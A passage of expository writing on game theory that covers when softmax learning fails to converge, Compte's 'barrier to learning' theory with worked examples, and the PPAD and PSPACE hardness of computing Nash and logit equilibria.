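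Below the threshold, the rule does not converge in some games, whatever the learning rate. One example is rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a draw pays 0 and a loss pays −2. Uniform play is a logit equilibrium at every temperature, but if τ is below 1/6, a small deviation from it grows at each step for any η, and the players spiral away. In the running example, a small enough η always converges. This version of rock-paper-scissors differs because losses are larger than wins, so the game is not zero-sum and the players' circling can grow.

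Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, builds a theory of behaviour on this kind of instability. Players make full softmax responses to one another. As long as play settles down, they gain experience and their precision λ rises a little. If play stops settling, their payoff estimates cannot improve, so λ stays where it is. The highest λ that players can reach this way from zero is the game's barrier to learning, and the theory predicts the logit equilibrium at that λ. Compte shows that games with no pure equilibrium almost always have such a barrier, because full responses to a mixed equilibrium become unstable at high precision.

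Some games have a barrier even though they have a pure equilibrium that would be stable once reached. In Compte's example, three actions beat one another in a cycle, with 2 for the winner and nothing for the loser. A fourth action earns the same as the first against those three. Against the fourth action, the fourth earns 1, the first earns θ < 1, and the other two earn nothing. Everyone playing the fourth action is a strict equilibrium, and full responses near it are stable at high precision. Players reach it if θ is 0.49, but if θ is 0.9 they get stuck at λ = 2.42, where they choose the fourth action only 30% of the time, and play would not be stable again until λ reached 29.

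The gap can be wide in more familiar games too. In one, two players each choose an exit time from 1 to 100. The prize equals the earlier of the two times, and whoever leaves first takes 70% of it. Each player wants to leave just before the other, which pushes the equilibrium towards early exits. Compte finds a barrier at λ = 0.3, where the most likely exit time is 42, and cycling from there until λ is about 30.

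In the running example, the barrier is at a temperature of about 0.60, where p = 0.880 and q = 0.220. In McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey's version of this game, Column players chose L 22.7% of the time, very close to the prediction, but Row players chose T 64.2% of the time, far below it. The theory predicts the effect of payoff scale better. Multiplying all the payoffs by four moves the barrier but doesn't change the predicted play, and the participants' play barely changed.

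The weak point is the assumption that players respond fully. Compte acknowledges that players who adjust a little at a time face much lower barriers or none. In the rock-paper-scissors game above, full responses become unstable below τ = 0.88, while gradual responses become unstable only below τ = 0.17. The prediction therefore depends on how fast people adjust, which is as hard to know in advance as λ.

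### Why no method works for every game

A better learning rule could fix some of these failures, but probably not all. A logit equilibrium at τ = ε/log m is an ε-Nash equilibrium, by the bound linking the two gaps. So a method that quickly found low-temperature logit equilibria in every game would also quickly find approximate Nash equilibria in every game, and there is strong evidence that no such method exists.

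The evidence comes from the complexity class PPAD. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes it, roughly, as the search problems guaranteed a solution for the same combinatorial reason that every game has a Nash equilibrium. Suppose every point in a huge but finite network of one-way links has at most one link in and one link out. A line that starts at a point with a link out and none in must end somewhere, but finding that end may mean walking the whole line. The principal branch is similar: it starts at uniform play, which is known, and is guaranteed to end at a Nash equilibrium.

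*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) explains the proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. The problem is not classified as NP-complete because NP-completeness applies to yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-complete for two players with n actions each, even if ε shrinks only as fast as one over a polynomial in n.

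For a small constant ε, an algorithm can find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in time that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of actions n but more slowly than an exponential. Aviad Rubinstein showed, under plausible assumptions, that no algorithm can be much faster. The corresponding logit temperature, ε/log n, falls very slowly as the game grows. Logit equilibria of two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1 are thus easy to compute at any temperature above 1/2 and hard to compute at temperatures not very far below it. At τ = 1/2 with 100 actions, the Nash gap of a logit equilibrium could be as large as any gap in the game, so computing logit equilibria in the easy range doesn't help find approximate Nash equilibria.

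Computing the particular equilibrium at the end of a path may be harder still. Goldberg describes results showing that it is PSPACE-complete to compute the specific equilibria found by homotopy methods, which follow a path from an easy problem to a hard one. PSPACE contains all of NP and PPAD. These results are about homotopy methods in general, so the logit path would need its own proof.

These hardness results concern the worst case. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* notes that one can debate how often such hardness appears in practice, and path-following solves many small games in moments. The worst-case results also don't apply to several large classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games, zero-sum networks and potential games. But the exception for zero-sum networks requires the game to have a last stage. If play continues indefinitely with discounted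 payoffs, finding an approximate equilibrium in strategies that do not change over time is PPAD-hard.
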